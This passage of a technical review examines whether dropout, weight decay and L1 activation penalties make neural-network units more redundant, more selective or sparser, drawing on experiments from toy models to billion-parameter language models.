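A stronger reason for local codes is that their units are usually inactive. A unit that fires for one of ten equally common classes is off for 90% of inputs, and dropping it has no effect on those inputs. At a dropout rate of 20%, it is dropped while active on only 2% of presentations, compared with 10% for a unit that is active for half of the classes. This advantage applies only to units that switch on for their class. Gale and colleagues also counted units that switch off for their class, and dropping one of those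 falsely signals that the class is present.

There is also a problem with the numbers. If the local codes were the network's main protection, there should be enough of them to cover each class. Dividing the mean counts equally among ten classes gives the following:

| Dropout rate | Local codes per class | Chance that dropout silences all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 7% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 24% |
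| 70% | 3.5 | 29% |
| 90% | 7.4 | 46% |

These chances are lower bounds, because dividing the copies unevenly among classes would raise them. To reduce the chance to 1%, a network would need 7 copies per class at 50% dropout and 44 at 90%. The networks added local codes as dropout increased, but far too few to compensate. Most of the information that survives heavy dropout must therefore be in units that failed the disjointness test. Some of those units could have failed narrowly, since one stray pattern is enough to disqualify a unit.

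The test could also inflate the increase in local codes. The required gap of 0.05 is fixed, so anything that pushes a unit's activations further apart adds to the count. When longer training produced more local codes, Gale and colleagues suspected that units that were almost selective had crossed the threshold. Dropout might have the same effect by making each unit give a stronger signal.

Noise can favour local codes, but noise in the input data can also remove them. When Gale and colleagues randomly switched off bits in the block that the members of a class share, the number of local codes fell quickly, and none remained once they had switched off about 40% of the block. This noise damages the shortcut that the shared bits provide, whereas noise in the hidden layer makes units unreliable but leaves the shortcut intact.

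### Scattered class information in an image classifier

Zhou and colleagues got a different result when they dropped half of the feature maps in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) of the AlexNet trained on scenes. Their baseline already used dropout in its two large fully connected layers. The worst-class losses in conv5 were smaller with the added dropout, and they concluded that it had spread class information across the units.

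Ablating one unit at a time can't distinguish spreading information across units from copying it, because removing a single unit does little harm in either case. When the information is copied, the remaining duplicates still carry it.

A second test can distinguish spreading from copying. Zhou and colleagues used network dissection, which compares where a unit responds in an image with regions that people have labelled for 1,198 visual concepts, and counts the unit as interpretable if the two overlap enough. If dropout copied a bed detector, every copy would count as interpretable, so copying should leave the number of interpretable units the same or raise it. The number fell sharply with dropout. In conv5, dropout therefore seems to have spread information over units that are individually less interpretable.

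The change lowered accuracy by two points and did not make the whole network less reliant on single units. Worst-class losses rose in conv4, the layer below, an increase that Zhou and colleagues describe as compensation. Training may have concentrated class information just before the layer where the noise began. Dropout would therefore appear to reduce reliance on single units if only conv5 were examined, but to increase it if only conv4 were.

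### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Ablation shows redundancy only through its effect on accuracy. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured it in the activations. They used partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into parts:

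$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S .$$

The redundant part $R$ is available from either source alone. The unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ are each available from only one source, and the synergistic part $S$ is available only from both together. For example, with two units as sources and a target that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the one bit of information is redundant if both units copy the target. If one unit copies it and the other is random, the bit is unique. If the target is 1 exactly when the two units differ, the bit is synergistic.

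Proca and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of ten units, each trained on one of two tasks with two input bits. In COPY, the output equals the first bit and the second is irrelevant. In XOR, the output depends on whether the bits differ, so the network has to combine them. They trained the networks at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and measured what information pairs of units in one layer carried about the activity of the next.

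Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. In the COPY networks, it also led the hidden units to repeat the relevant information and take less from the irrelevant second bit. Proca and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lange and colleagues (2022) that dropout made units more alike, so they formed clearer clusters. This finding is closer to direct evidence of copying than any ablation curve is.

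The extra redundancy helped networks trained on COPY more than those trained on XOR. Proca and colleagues removed units in order of their synergy with the rest of the layer. After training with dropout, COPY networks kept working until more than half of their units had been removed. XOR networks still failed quickly when the most synergistic units were removed first, although they performed much better when the least synergistic were removed first. Repeating a single bit is enough to protect it, whereas protecting a combination requires the network to keep all its parts available together.

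This result may depend on the size of the networks. With ten units per layer and a dropout rate of 0.5, only five are present on average, which leaves little room to repeat an entire XOR circuit. Redundancy between two units also doesn't imply that either is local, since two units that each respond to dogs, cars and rain can carry the same information.

### Capacity and the spread of variance

Redundancy leaves less room for other information. Marshall and Kirchner describe an error-correcting code that keeps a fraction $1-D$ of a layer's capacity at dropout rate $D$. Their proof uses a code in which no unit ever takes the value zero, so a zero reaching the next layer always marks a dropped unit. Excluding that one value barely reduces capacity when activations have high precision. No code can keep a larger fraction, because it would also exceed the known limit for a channel that erases a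 fraction $D$ of its messages.

Over five layers at a dropout rate of 0.5, a redundant code can keep about 50% of the capacity, while a code with no redundancy keeps 3%. Marshall and Kirchner found that information did not decay exponentially with depth in a very deep network trained to preserve its input under dropout, so networks can learn some form of error correction.

Real networks with dropout probably don't use the code in the proof. That code has no silent units, but Srivastava and colleagues found a sharp peak at zero in the activations of networks trained with dropout. The fraction $1-D$ is an upper limit for any code, so it doesn't show whether training reaches it with copies or with something more elaborate.

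To look for redundancy in trained networks, Marshall and Kirchner examined the eigenspectrum of the activations. The eigenspectrum lists, from largest to smallest, the variance along each of a layer's principal components, which are the independent directions along which its activations vary. If ten units all copy one feature, all of the variance lies in a single direction, whereas if they carry ten unrelated features of equal strength, it is split equally among ten directions. A fast decay in the eigenspectrum indicates redundancy. The eigenspectra roughly followed a power law, in which the variance of component $k$ is proportional to $k^\alpha$. With $\alpha=-1$, the 50th component has a fifth of the variance of the 10th, and with $\alpha=-2$ it has a twenty-fifth.

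In an autoencoder for small photographs, the eigenspectrum generally decayed faster at higher dropout rates. In the middle and late layers, it also looked more like a step, with some directions carrying variance and the rest carrying almost none. Marshall and Kirchner take this as a sign of error correction, though they did not identify the code. Random mixtures of a layer's units also explained more of the variation in the input as dropout increased, as expected if many different sets of units carry the same information.

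The eigenspectrum can't distinguish copying from spreading. Rotating a layer's activations leaves it unchanged, even when the rotation turns units that each copy a single feature into units that all respond to several. The eigenspectrum of a code with several dedicated units per feature would also decay faster.

### Fewer features, but not less mixing

If redundancy uses up capacity, a network trained with dropout should represent fewer things. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a larger set. They calculated each feature's share $p_i$ of the total feature activity and defined the number of effective features as

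$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Eight features with equal shares give an effective number of features $F=8$. Four features with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give about 3.4, because features with smaller shares contribute less. Dividing $F$ by the number of units $N$ gives a measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer carries more effective features than it has units.

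One study trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on three parity tasks, each of which required deciding whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even. As the dropout rate increased from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. Narrow networks lost many features, while wide ones were less sensitive to dropout.

This can be consistent with Marshall and Kirchner's expectation that noise produces more polysemantic units, because units can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, eight units might carry eight features, one each. If dropout leads the network to keep only two features and give each of them four units, $F$ falls from 8 to 2, and $F/N$ from 1 to 0.25. A rotation within the layer could then mix both features into all eight units, making every unit polysemantic even though the layer carries far fewer features than it has dimensions.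 Bereska and colleagues similarly propose that redundancy uses up the layer's dimensions and the network drops its less essential features.

They call the finding preliminary, with good reason. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so some networks may have lost features because they failed to learn part of the task. $F$ can also fall when the features stay the same but become less equal in strength. Its absolute value depends on the sparse autoencoder's settings, so only comparisons under identical settings mean much.

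Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout reduces a network's capacity. With a dropout rate of 0.9 and 2,048 units in each of three hidden layers, their MNIST classifier had a test error of 2.7%. When they widened the layers to 2,560, 2,560 and 5,120 units, so that on average 256, 256 and 512 stayed active, the error fell to 1.7%.

### How far copies can reconcile the results

Most of these measurements would come out the same whether dropout copied information or spread it:

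| Measurement | If dropout adds local copies | If dropout spreads information redundantly | Result with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after random ablation | more robust | more robust | little loss up to the training rate (Morcos and colleagues) |
| Worst-class loss from removing one unit | smaller | smaller | smaller in conv5, larger in conv4 (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Redundancy between units | higher | higher | higher (Proca and colleagues) |
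| Decay of the eigenspectrum | faster | faster | generally faster (Marshall and Kirchner) |
| Effective features | fewer | fewer | fewer (Bereska and colleagues) |
| Number of local codes | higher | lower | lower at 20%, higher from 50% (Gale and colleagues) |
| Number of interpretable units | same or higher | lower | lower in conv5 (Zhou and colleagues) |

Together, the first five rows are good evidence that dropout adds redundancy. Only the last two bear on the form of that redundancy, and their results conflict. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the number of local codes quadrupled at a dropout rate of 90%, while Zhou and colleagues used 50%. At 50%, the mean number of local codes in the small networks was only 12% higher than without dropout, whereas Zhou and colleagues found a sharp fall.

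The number of available units is a plausible reason for the rest. At a 50% dropout rate, keeping the chance of losing every copy of a feature below 1% takes 7 copies. With one feature per class, ten classes would need 70 units, which would easily fit in a hidden layer of several hundred. The same calculation for 365 scene classes gives 2,555 feature maps, but conv5 in AlexNet has 256. Those maps mostly detect objects and parts of scenes, so the number of classes is only a rough guide to how many features the layer has to represent. But if the layer has no room for copies, it can make a feature redundant only by having it share units with other features. The parity networks fit this explanation, since only the narrow ones lost many features under dropout.

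Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the room for copies while counting local units, and the two experiments also differ in other ways. Each artificial class had a block of bits that a single unit could detect, while bedrooms have no such fixed feature. The small networks had to produce a distributed output pattern, but the scene classifier has one output per class. Gale and colleagues found far fewer local codes when they used one output per class. The measures also differ. A unit's activations for one class can be completely separate from its activations for all other classes, yet the unit can still match none of the 1,198 labelled concepts. A good bed detector would fail the disjointness test if a bed appeared in a photograph of another kind of room.

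Copying local codes is a reasonable but incomplete explanation of what dropout does in a small network with few classes and spare units. It doesn't explain why local codes became rarer at a dropout rate of 20%, or why the digit classifiers trained on true labels were equally robust at all three rates. At high dropout rates, the small networks also had far too few local codes for copies alone to protect their classes.

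## Does weight decay concentrate a code or spread it?

There is much less direct evidence about weight decay than about dropout. Few researchers have varied weight decay while examining individual units, and those few used different networks and measures. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because weight decay on two layers gives the same penalty whether one unit or four interchangeable units perform a function. The evidence suggests that weight decay can leave a network with far fewer working units, but the remaining units may not have clearer meanings, because each may have to perform more functions.

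### Fewer working units

Weight decay can switch off a large part of a convolutional network. According to *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), some feature maps in networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation no longer respond to any input after training. This happens only when training includes weight decay or a squared penalty on the weights. In VGG-16, trained on small photographs in 10 or 100 classes, 70–80% of the feature maps can be switched off. This is roughly what the L1 equivalence predicts, since an L1 penalty over units switches off those that contribute too little.

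A follow-up, *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), proposes that regularisation affects selective units disproportionately. A simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose a unit is active on a share $p$ of inputs, and each of those inputs pulls one of its weights upward with strength $g$. Weight decay pulls the weight down by $\lambda w$ at every step, whether or not the unit is active. The two pulls balance at

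$$w = \frac{p\,g}{\lambda},$$

so a unit that is active for one class in ten ends up with a tenth of the weight of a unit that is always active. (In practice $g$ would grow as the weight shrank and errors increased, which would narrow the gap.) Dropout treats rare units more gently, because its penalty on a unit is smaller the less often the unit is active.

If weight decay removes selective units but the network still performs well, the remaining units must be doing what the removed units did. Weight decay also favours less selective units in the earlier two-input example, because when both inputs need the same output, one unit that responds to both incurs a smaller penalty than two specialised units. A network could therefore concentrate its code in fewer units while making each of them less selective. Testing this conjecture would require measuring the selectivity of the surviving units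 at several strengths of weight decay.

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, did remove units from networks trained with and without weight decay, and found little difference. They trained versions of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size, with three networks per setting. They measured two properties:

- Prunability is the share of units that can be removed at random before more than 20% of the network's answers change.
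- Redundancy is the share of units left over after counting the independent directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in a layer's activations.

When Casper and colleagues doubled a network's width, the number of prunable or redundant units typically more than doubled. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation had only modest effects on this trend, whether used separately or together.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the dead units in VGG-16, because random removal is a poor way to detect dead units. If 75 of a layer's 100 units are dead, removing 20 at random takes out about 5 of the 25 working units, the same share as in a layer with no dead units, even though all 75 dead units could be removed without any effect. The redundancy measure would detect dead units, since a unit that is always zero adds no variation. But the AlexNets may have had few of them, because they had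 no batch normalisation and Casper and colleagues trained them with ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which produces fewer dead units than adaptive optimisers do. They also compared trends across widths, so their result gives little evidence of how a network of fixed width changes as weight decay increases.

### Selectivity and activation sparsity

Park (2022), in *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, an undergraduate thesis, varied the strength of weight decay over a much wider range. Park trained networks with 256 sigmoid hidden units on MNIST, using four optimisers and 11 strengths of weight decay from 0.00001 to 10. There were three runs per setting. Selectivity was the class selectivity index, and sparsity was Hoyer's measure,

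$$\frac{\sqrt{N} - \sum_j c_j \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt{N}-1},$$

where $c_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $N$ is the number of units. It is 0 when all units are equally active and 1 when only one is active.

With all four optimisers, stronger weight decay lowered sparsity, selectivity and test accuracy together. Park suggested that sparsity and selectivity fell because accuracy fell. At the strongest settings, all three could have fallen simply because weight decay shrank the sigmoid units' weights and biases to nearly zero. Each unit's activation would then be about 0.5 for every input, so sparsity and selectivity would be close to zero and the network couldn't tell the digits apart.

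Milder decay can also lower the index without moving information between units. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives an input sum of 4 for its preferred class and −4 for all others. Its activations are 0.98 and 0.02, and its index is 0.96. Dividing its weights and constant by 4 lowers the index to 0.46, and dividing them by 40 lowers it to 0.05. The unit still separates its class perfectly, although the next layer needs larger weights to use the weaker signal. In a ReLU unit, the same shrinking would leave the index unchanged because both averages would fall by the same factor. Park's result may therefore depend on the use of sigmoid units.

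But accuracy alone doesn't determine selectivity. In Park's baseline networks with one hidden layer, Adagrad and Adam both reached a test accuracy of 98.1%, but the average index was 0.65 with Adagrad and 0.39 with Adam. When Park varied the learning rate, sparsity and selectivity peaked at a slightly higher rate than accuracy did. Separating the effect of weight decay from that of accuracy would require comparing equally accurate networks.

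*Activity Sparsity Complements Weight Sparsity for Efficient RNN Inference* (Mukherji, Schöne and colleagues, 2023) partly separates the two in recurrent language models. The models read text one word at a time and are event-based, meaning that each unit passes on its state only if the state reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends zero. The researchers trained them on WikiText-2, about 2.5 million words of Wikipedia articles, and varied the decay on the weights and on the constants (biases) separately.

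Language modelling was best at a weight decay of about 0.14. More decay on the weights made more units active, while decay on the biases had a limited effect. Worse performance can't explain this loss of sparsity, because the models improved as decay increased toward 0.14. A second paper, *Weight Sparsity Complements Activity Sparsity in Neuromorphic Language Models* (Mukherji, Mayr and colleagues, 2024), describes this as a way to trade weight regularisation for sparse activations.

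Their explanation is that the weights and biases tend to be negative, which keeps units below their thresholds, and that weight decay pulls the weights back toward zero. But shrinking all the weights and biases by the same proportion would not make more units active. Suppose a unit's signal is normally distributed with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the unit is active when the signal reaches 0.5. It is then active 6.7% of the time. Halving the weights and biases halves both the average and the standard deviation, so the unit is active only 2.3% of the time. If the average instead rises to −0.5 but the standard deviation falls only to 0.8, the unit is active 10.6% of the time. So weight decay must have moved the average toward zero by a larger proportion than it reduced the standard deviation, perhaps because many of the negative weights did little to improve predictions.

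Weight decay made more units active in this recurrent network but silenced feature maps in the convolutional networks. Its effect on activation sparsity depends on what keeps units silent. Counting active units doesn't show whether the additional units duplicate existing information, represent new features or mix several features.

### Fewer features or fewer units?

Weight decay can also change how many features a layer represents. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a toy model that compresses $n$ features into $m$ linear units and then tries to recover them:

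$$h = W^{\top}x, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b).$$

Each feature $i$ is present with its own probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and has a strength between 0 and 2 when present. Row $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the vector that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if this vector is longer than 1/2, so their measure of superposition is

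$$\phi_{1/2} = \frac{\text{number of features with } \|W_i\| > 1/2}{n}.$$

The cut-off works well in this model because most vectors have a length near 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 units. With small weight decay, $\phi_{1/2}$ was close to 1, so nearly all the features shared the few available dimensions. With large weight decay, it was roughly $m/n$, which corresponds to about one feature per dimension.

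The rarest features are the first to go, as a single feature shows. If we ignore the bias and any overlap with other features, the output is $s x_i$, where $s = \|W_i\|^2$. The expected squared error plus a squared weight penalty is then

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,p_i\,(1-s)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,s ,$$

where $4/3$ is the average squared strength of a feature that is present. The best value is $s = 1 - 3\lambda/(16p_i)$, or zero if this is negative. With $\lambda = 0.016$, the network drops every feature that is present in fewer than 3 of 1,000 inputs.

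Some of the values that Liu and colleagues call small weight decay are negative. Their main examples of strong superposition use a setting of −1, which moves a vector's length $\ell$ toward 1 by $\eta(1-\ell)$ at each training step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The setting itself therefore makes a high $\phi_{1/2}$ likely. They also found strong superposition in the output layers of four families of language models, treating each vocabulary item as a feature. Those models did not need negative weight decay. Liu and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the cross-entropy loss or the models' many dimensions could be responsible.

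Representing fewer features is different from using fewer units for each feature. Here are four ways to represent up to four features in two units:

| Vectors for the four features | $\phi_{1/2}$ | Units used by each represented feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| The same vectors, rotated by 45° | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), and two zero vectors | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same vectors, rotated by 45° | 0.5 | 2 |

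Rotating the hidden layer changes how many units each feature uses but not $\phi_{1/2}$. Because the hidden units in this model are linear, the rotation also leaves the loss and the weight penalty unchanged. So neither the loss nor the penalty favors using one unit per feature over spreading each feature across all of them, however strong the weight decay is.

Weight decay doesn't always make a network drop features, either. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network on real text. Its inputs recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, so many features were correlated ("December" and "Christmas", for example). With 200 hidden units, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 units but reappeared when training included weight decay.

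Prieto and colleagues explain this by comparing the sum of squared weights in two solutions. If every feature has its own vector of length about 1 and the ReLU filters out interference, the sum is about the number of features. If correlated features share directions and help to reconstruct each other, the sum can be as low as the number of hidden units. For 10,000 words and 800 units, the two sums are about 10,000 and 800. The second solution works well only if a few directions account for most of the variation in the data. Liu and colleagues used independent features, so their model had no correlations to use.

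Liu and colleagues' measure, $\phi_{1/2}$, could miss features that share directions. In the lower-loss solution for 800 units, the average squared length of a word's vector is 0.08, which corresponds to a length of about 0.28. As a smaller example, suppose twelve month features vary in only two dimensions and the network arranges them evenly in a circle. It can reconstruct all twelve perfectly with vectors of length 0.41, but $\phi_{1/2}$ would be zero because every vector is shorter than 1/2.

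### Low rank can still involve every unit

Sharing directions is closely related to low rank. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its outputs. A mapping's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its independent directions. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given mapping is twice the sum of its singular values. For the earlier network, which stretched one input by 3 and the other by 1, this minimum was 2 × (3 + 1) = 8. Weight decay therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the singular values and can reduce the weakest to zero, which lowers the rank. The clusters that Prieto and colleagues found are indirect evidence of a similar effect in ReLU networks trained on text.

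A layer of low rank can still use all of its units. In the earlier one-output example, the incoming weight matrix has rank 1 whether one unit does the whole job or four share it equally. Removing the single working unit eliminates the signal, while removing one of the four reduces it by a quarter. Rank measures how many independent things a layer's weights can pick out, and one thing can be present in every unit. (The rank of the activations can also be higher than that of the weights. Two ReLU units with incoming weights of 1 and −1 have a weight matrix of rank 1, but one responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones.)

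Low rank doesn't guarantee robustness, either. Casper and colleagues constructed networks in which units are redundant but removing any one of them does serious damage. For example, two units with identical activations of 1 could contribute 5 and −4 to an output of 1. Either unit's activation can be calculated from the other's, but removing one changes the output to −4 or 5. Weight decay penalizes this arrangement heavily. When it applies to both layers, the penalty is at least twice the sum of the absolute contributions. That minimum is 18 here, compared with 2 if each unit contributes 1/2.

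### Optimisers and normalisation

The effect of a given amount of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient $g$ by $\sqrt{v}$, a running measure of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If the gradient includes a squared penalty, Adam divides the penalty too. A variant called AdamW applies the decay separately. Leaving out momentum, the two updates are

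$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{g+\lambda w}{\sqrt{v}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}} - \eta\lambda w .$$

If two weights of size 1 have typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, and $\lambda = 0.001$, Adam with a squared penalty shrinks the first weight by $0.001\eta$ per step and the second by about $0.1\eta$. AdamW shrinks both by $0.001\eta$.

A selective unit receives gradients from few inputs, so its typical gradients may be small and the squared penalty may shrink its weights especially fast. This fits the finding in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* that, with adaptive optimisers, a squared penalty produces more dead units than weight decay does. With either kind of regularisation, adaptive optimisers also produce more dead units than ordinary gradient descent. *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks*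 suggests that adaptive optimisers may learn more selective features to begin with, but says this needs further study. Coefficients from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. Mukherji and colleagues found their optimum of 0.14 with AdamW, and the same coefficient would have a different effect in a network trained with Adam and a squared penalty.

The two-layer calculation no longer applies with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's input sum, so multiplying all the unit's incoming weights by a positive number has essentially no effect on its activation. Weight decay can therefore shrink those weights without changing the code, and the outgoing weights don't have to grow to compensate.

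In a network with batch normalisation, smaller incoming weights change how the network trains. If the weights shrink by half, a step of the same size changes their direction twice as much. The gradient also doubles, because the output responds twice as strongly to a given change in the weights. Under plain gradient descent, halving the weights therefore affects their direction as much as quadrupling the learning rate would. Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate in the sweep where they found a close link between robustness to ablation and accuracy. Changing the weight decay could alter an ablation curve by changing the effective learning rate, even if the penalty did not favour a different code.

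This also means that smaller incoming weights alone cannot explain the dead feature maps, which appeared in networks with batch normalisation. Weight decay might cause them through the scale and shift that batch normalisation usually learns for each unit. With a scale of 1 and a shift of −1, a unit with normally distributed inputs is active about 16% of the time. If the scale shrinks to 0.2 while the shift stays at −1, the unit is active on only about one input in 3.5 million. Whether this happens depends partly on whether training applies weight decay to the scale, the shift or both.

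## Do L1 activation penalties produce units that each mean one thing?

Weight decay can make units inactive as a side effect, but an L1 activation penalty applies directly to their activity. In the one-output example, spreading the work over $n$ units multiplied this penalty by $\sqrt n$, so the penalty favoured a single unit. The experiments show that it reliably makes fewer units active on each input, but they give much weaker support for the idea that each of those units responds to one feature.

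### How a constant slope produces exact zeros

Suppose a network would do best on some input if a unit's activation $h$ were $a$, and its loss rises as $\frac12(h-a)^2$ when $h$ moves away from that value. A ReLU's activation is never negative, so an L1 penalty adds $\lambda h$ to the loss. A squared penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}h^2$. The slopes of the total loss are then

$$(h-a)+\lambda \quad\text{(L1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (h-a)+\lambda h \quad\text{(squared)}.$$

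Gradient descent lowers $h$ as long as the slope is positive. With the L1 penalty, the slope at $h=0$ is $\lambda-a$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda$, this is still positive, so $h$ falls all the way to zero and stays there. The squared penalty doesn't push at all at $h=0$, so the slope there is $-a$ and gradient descent moves $h$ back up. The best values are $\max(a-\lambda,\,0)$ with the L1 penalty and $a/(1+\lambda)$ with the squared one. For $\lambda=0.1$ they are:

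| Best activation without a penalty | With L1 | With a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |

A network trained by gradient descent can't adjust its activations one by one, because many inputs share the same weights. When a unit's input sum is negative, the ReLU outputs exactly zero, and a small change in the unit's weights affects neither the loss nor the penalty on that input. Other inputs that activate the unit can still change its weights enough to make it active on this one. A unit that outputs zero on every input is called dead, and gradient descent can revive it only by changing the layers below.

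The L1 penalty is no harsher on rarely active units than on frequently active ones. If each input that activates a unit pulls its activation up with strength $g$, the net pull on the activation for that input is $g-\lambda$, whether there are ten such inputs or a million. Weight decay, by contrast, is harsher on rarely active units.

In 1996, Olshausen and Field trained a model to reconstruct patches of natural photographs, using a penalty that favoured few active units. The units came to respond to short edges at particular positions and angles, much like cells in the visual cortex. In 2011, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio combined an L1 activation penalty with ReLUs in deep networks.

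### Sparse activity and single meanings

The edge detectors of Olshausen and Field were both rarely active and easy to interpret, but a sparse code can also be distributed. Suppose a layer of 100 units represents 4,950 features, each by a different pair of units. If only one feature is present at a time, 98% of the units are silent on every input. Each unit still helps represent 99 features, so one active unit isn't enough to identify which feature is present.

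Sparsity limits how often the average unit is active. If an average of 1% of units are active on each input, the average unit is active on 1% of inputs, because both percentages are the share of active entries in the same table of inputs and units. But the inputs that activate a unit don't have to have anything in common, so an experiment has to measure meaning separately from sparsity.

### Sparsity in language models

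Cetin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on sparsity at scale. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 hidden units in each feed-forward layer, using 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They tried eight penalty coefficients from 0 to $10^{-4}$ and recommended $2\times10^{-5}$.

Without a penalty, 911 units per layer were active on an average token, so ReLUs alone kept 84% of units inactive. At the recommended coefficient, 29 were active, or 0.5%. Average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%, and cross-entropy rose about 2%, from 2.255 to 2.297, which is equivalent to a 4% increase in perplexity. At the highest coefficient, fewer than one unit per layer was active on average, although a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred.

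The range of L1 penalties that preserves accuracy is narrower than Cetin and colleagues suggest. They describe essentially no loss of accuracy up to $3\times10^{-5}$, but in their detailed results accuracy falls from 46.4% to 44.8% at that value. This loss is substantial, since going from 1.5 to 2 billion parameters with a third more training text gained them only 2.7 points. The 46.4% baseline also uses ReLUs, and the same model with the smoother SiLU function reached 47.1%.

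Larger models became sparser under the same penalty. The average number of active units fell from 39 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion, and accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the unpenalised model at every size. The larger models had more layers, but the layers were equally wide.

The number of active units also varied with the text. Fragments of web addresses such as "nih" and "gov", which usually precede a predictable token, activated the fewest units. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most, and the first tokens of a passage activated many more units than later ones. The models seem to use more units where there is more information to process. These counts don't measure whether each unit means one thing, because a unit that responds to "Vermont" could also respond to unrelated words.

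### Dead units

The number of active units settled after about 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps, as did the number of dead units. At the recommended coefficient, over 30% of units were dead, and stronger penalties increased that share. If 30% are dead and an average token activates 29 of the 5,632 units, the remaining units are each active on about 0.7% of tokens on average.

Cetin and colleagues count a unit as dead at a given step if it is inactive on all of that step's tokens, just over a million. A unit that responds to only one token in ten million would therefore count as dead at about 90% of steps. Some of the 30% could be units for rare features, although a third of the layer seems too many to explain this way.

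They tried two ways to prevent dead units:

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Active units per layer | Cross-entropy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ throughout | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$, with dead units revived | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| $3\times10^{-4}$, introduced late | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

The revival method acts after every training step. It shrinks the weights that keep a dead unit silent by a tenth and adds a little random noise to them. This almost eliminated dead units while leaving the same number active on each token, so a very sparse code does not need dead units. However, the cross-entropy did not improve. Either the network had little use for the extra units, or many of them became active now and then without learning anything useful. (The gain of 0.4 points in accuracy is small enough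 that it could be due to chance.)

The late penalty stayed at zero for 5,000 steps and then rose over the next 5,000. It also prevented most dead units, but an average of 108 units remained active per token, even though the final coefficient was 15 times the recommended one. Apparently, a denser code is hard to make sparse once the network has learned it. The same penalty can therefore produce different codes depending on when it begins, so early training matters here, as it did for class selectivity.

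### Specialised units under extreme sparsity

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, measured what units respond to, using two sets of computer-generated images whose underlying factors were all known. dSprites has black-and-white shapes that vary in five ways, such as size and position, and Shapes3D has coloured scenes that vary in six.

Their network was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They attached a sparse autoencoder that rewrote 4,096 of its activations using 8,192 units. After training the parts separately, they trained them together for 50 epochs while increasing sparsity. One version used an L1 penalty whose coefficient rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The other used Top-k, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ falling from 500 to 50.

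Roy and colleagues call a unit dead if it is active on fewer than 0.1% of test images, and specialised if its mutual information with at least one factor exceeds 0.5. The results are averages over three random seeds, and the last column follows from the two before it:

| Images and method | Dead units | Specialised units | Specialised share of living units |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, Top-k | 34.4% | 1,188 | 22% |
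| dSprites, L1 | 41.7% | 479 | 10% |
| Shapes3D, Top-k | 62.7% | 328 | 11% |
| Shapes3D, L1 | 90.6% | 86 | 11% |

On Shapes3D, L1 produced about a quarter as many specialised units as Top-k. It also left about a quarter as many living units, so a living unit was about as likely to be specialised under either method. On dSprites, a living unit was less than half as likely to be specialised under L1 as under Top-k.

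The dSprites comparison is uncertain because Roy and colleagues report two different counts of specialised units for Top-k at $k=50$. One table gives 1,188, while another gives 328 and lists 1,188 at $k=500$. A follow-up run that continues training at $k=50$ starts from about 1,188, which supports the higher count. If the lower count is right, L1 produced more specialised units than Top-k on dSprites.

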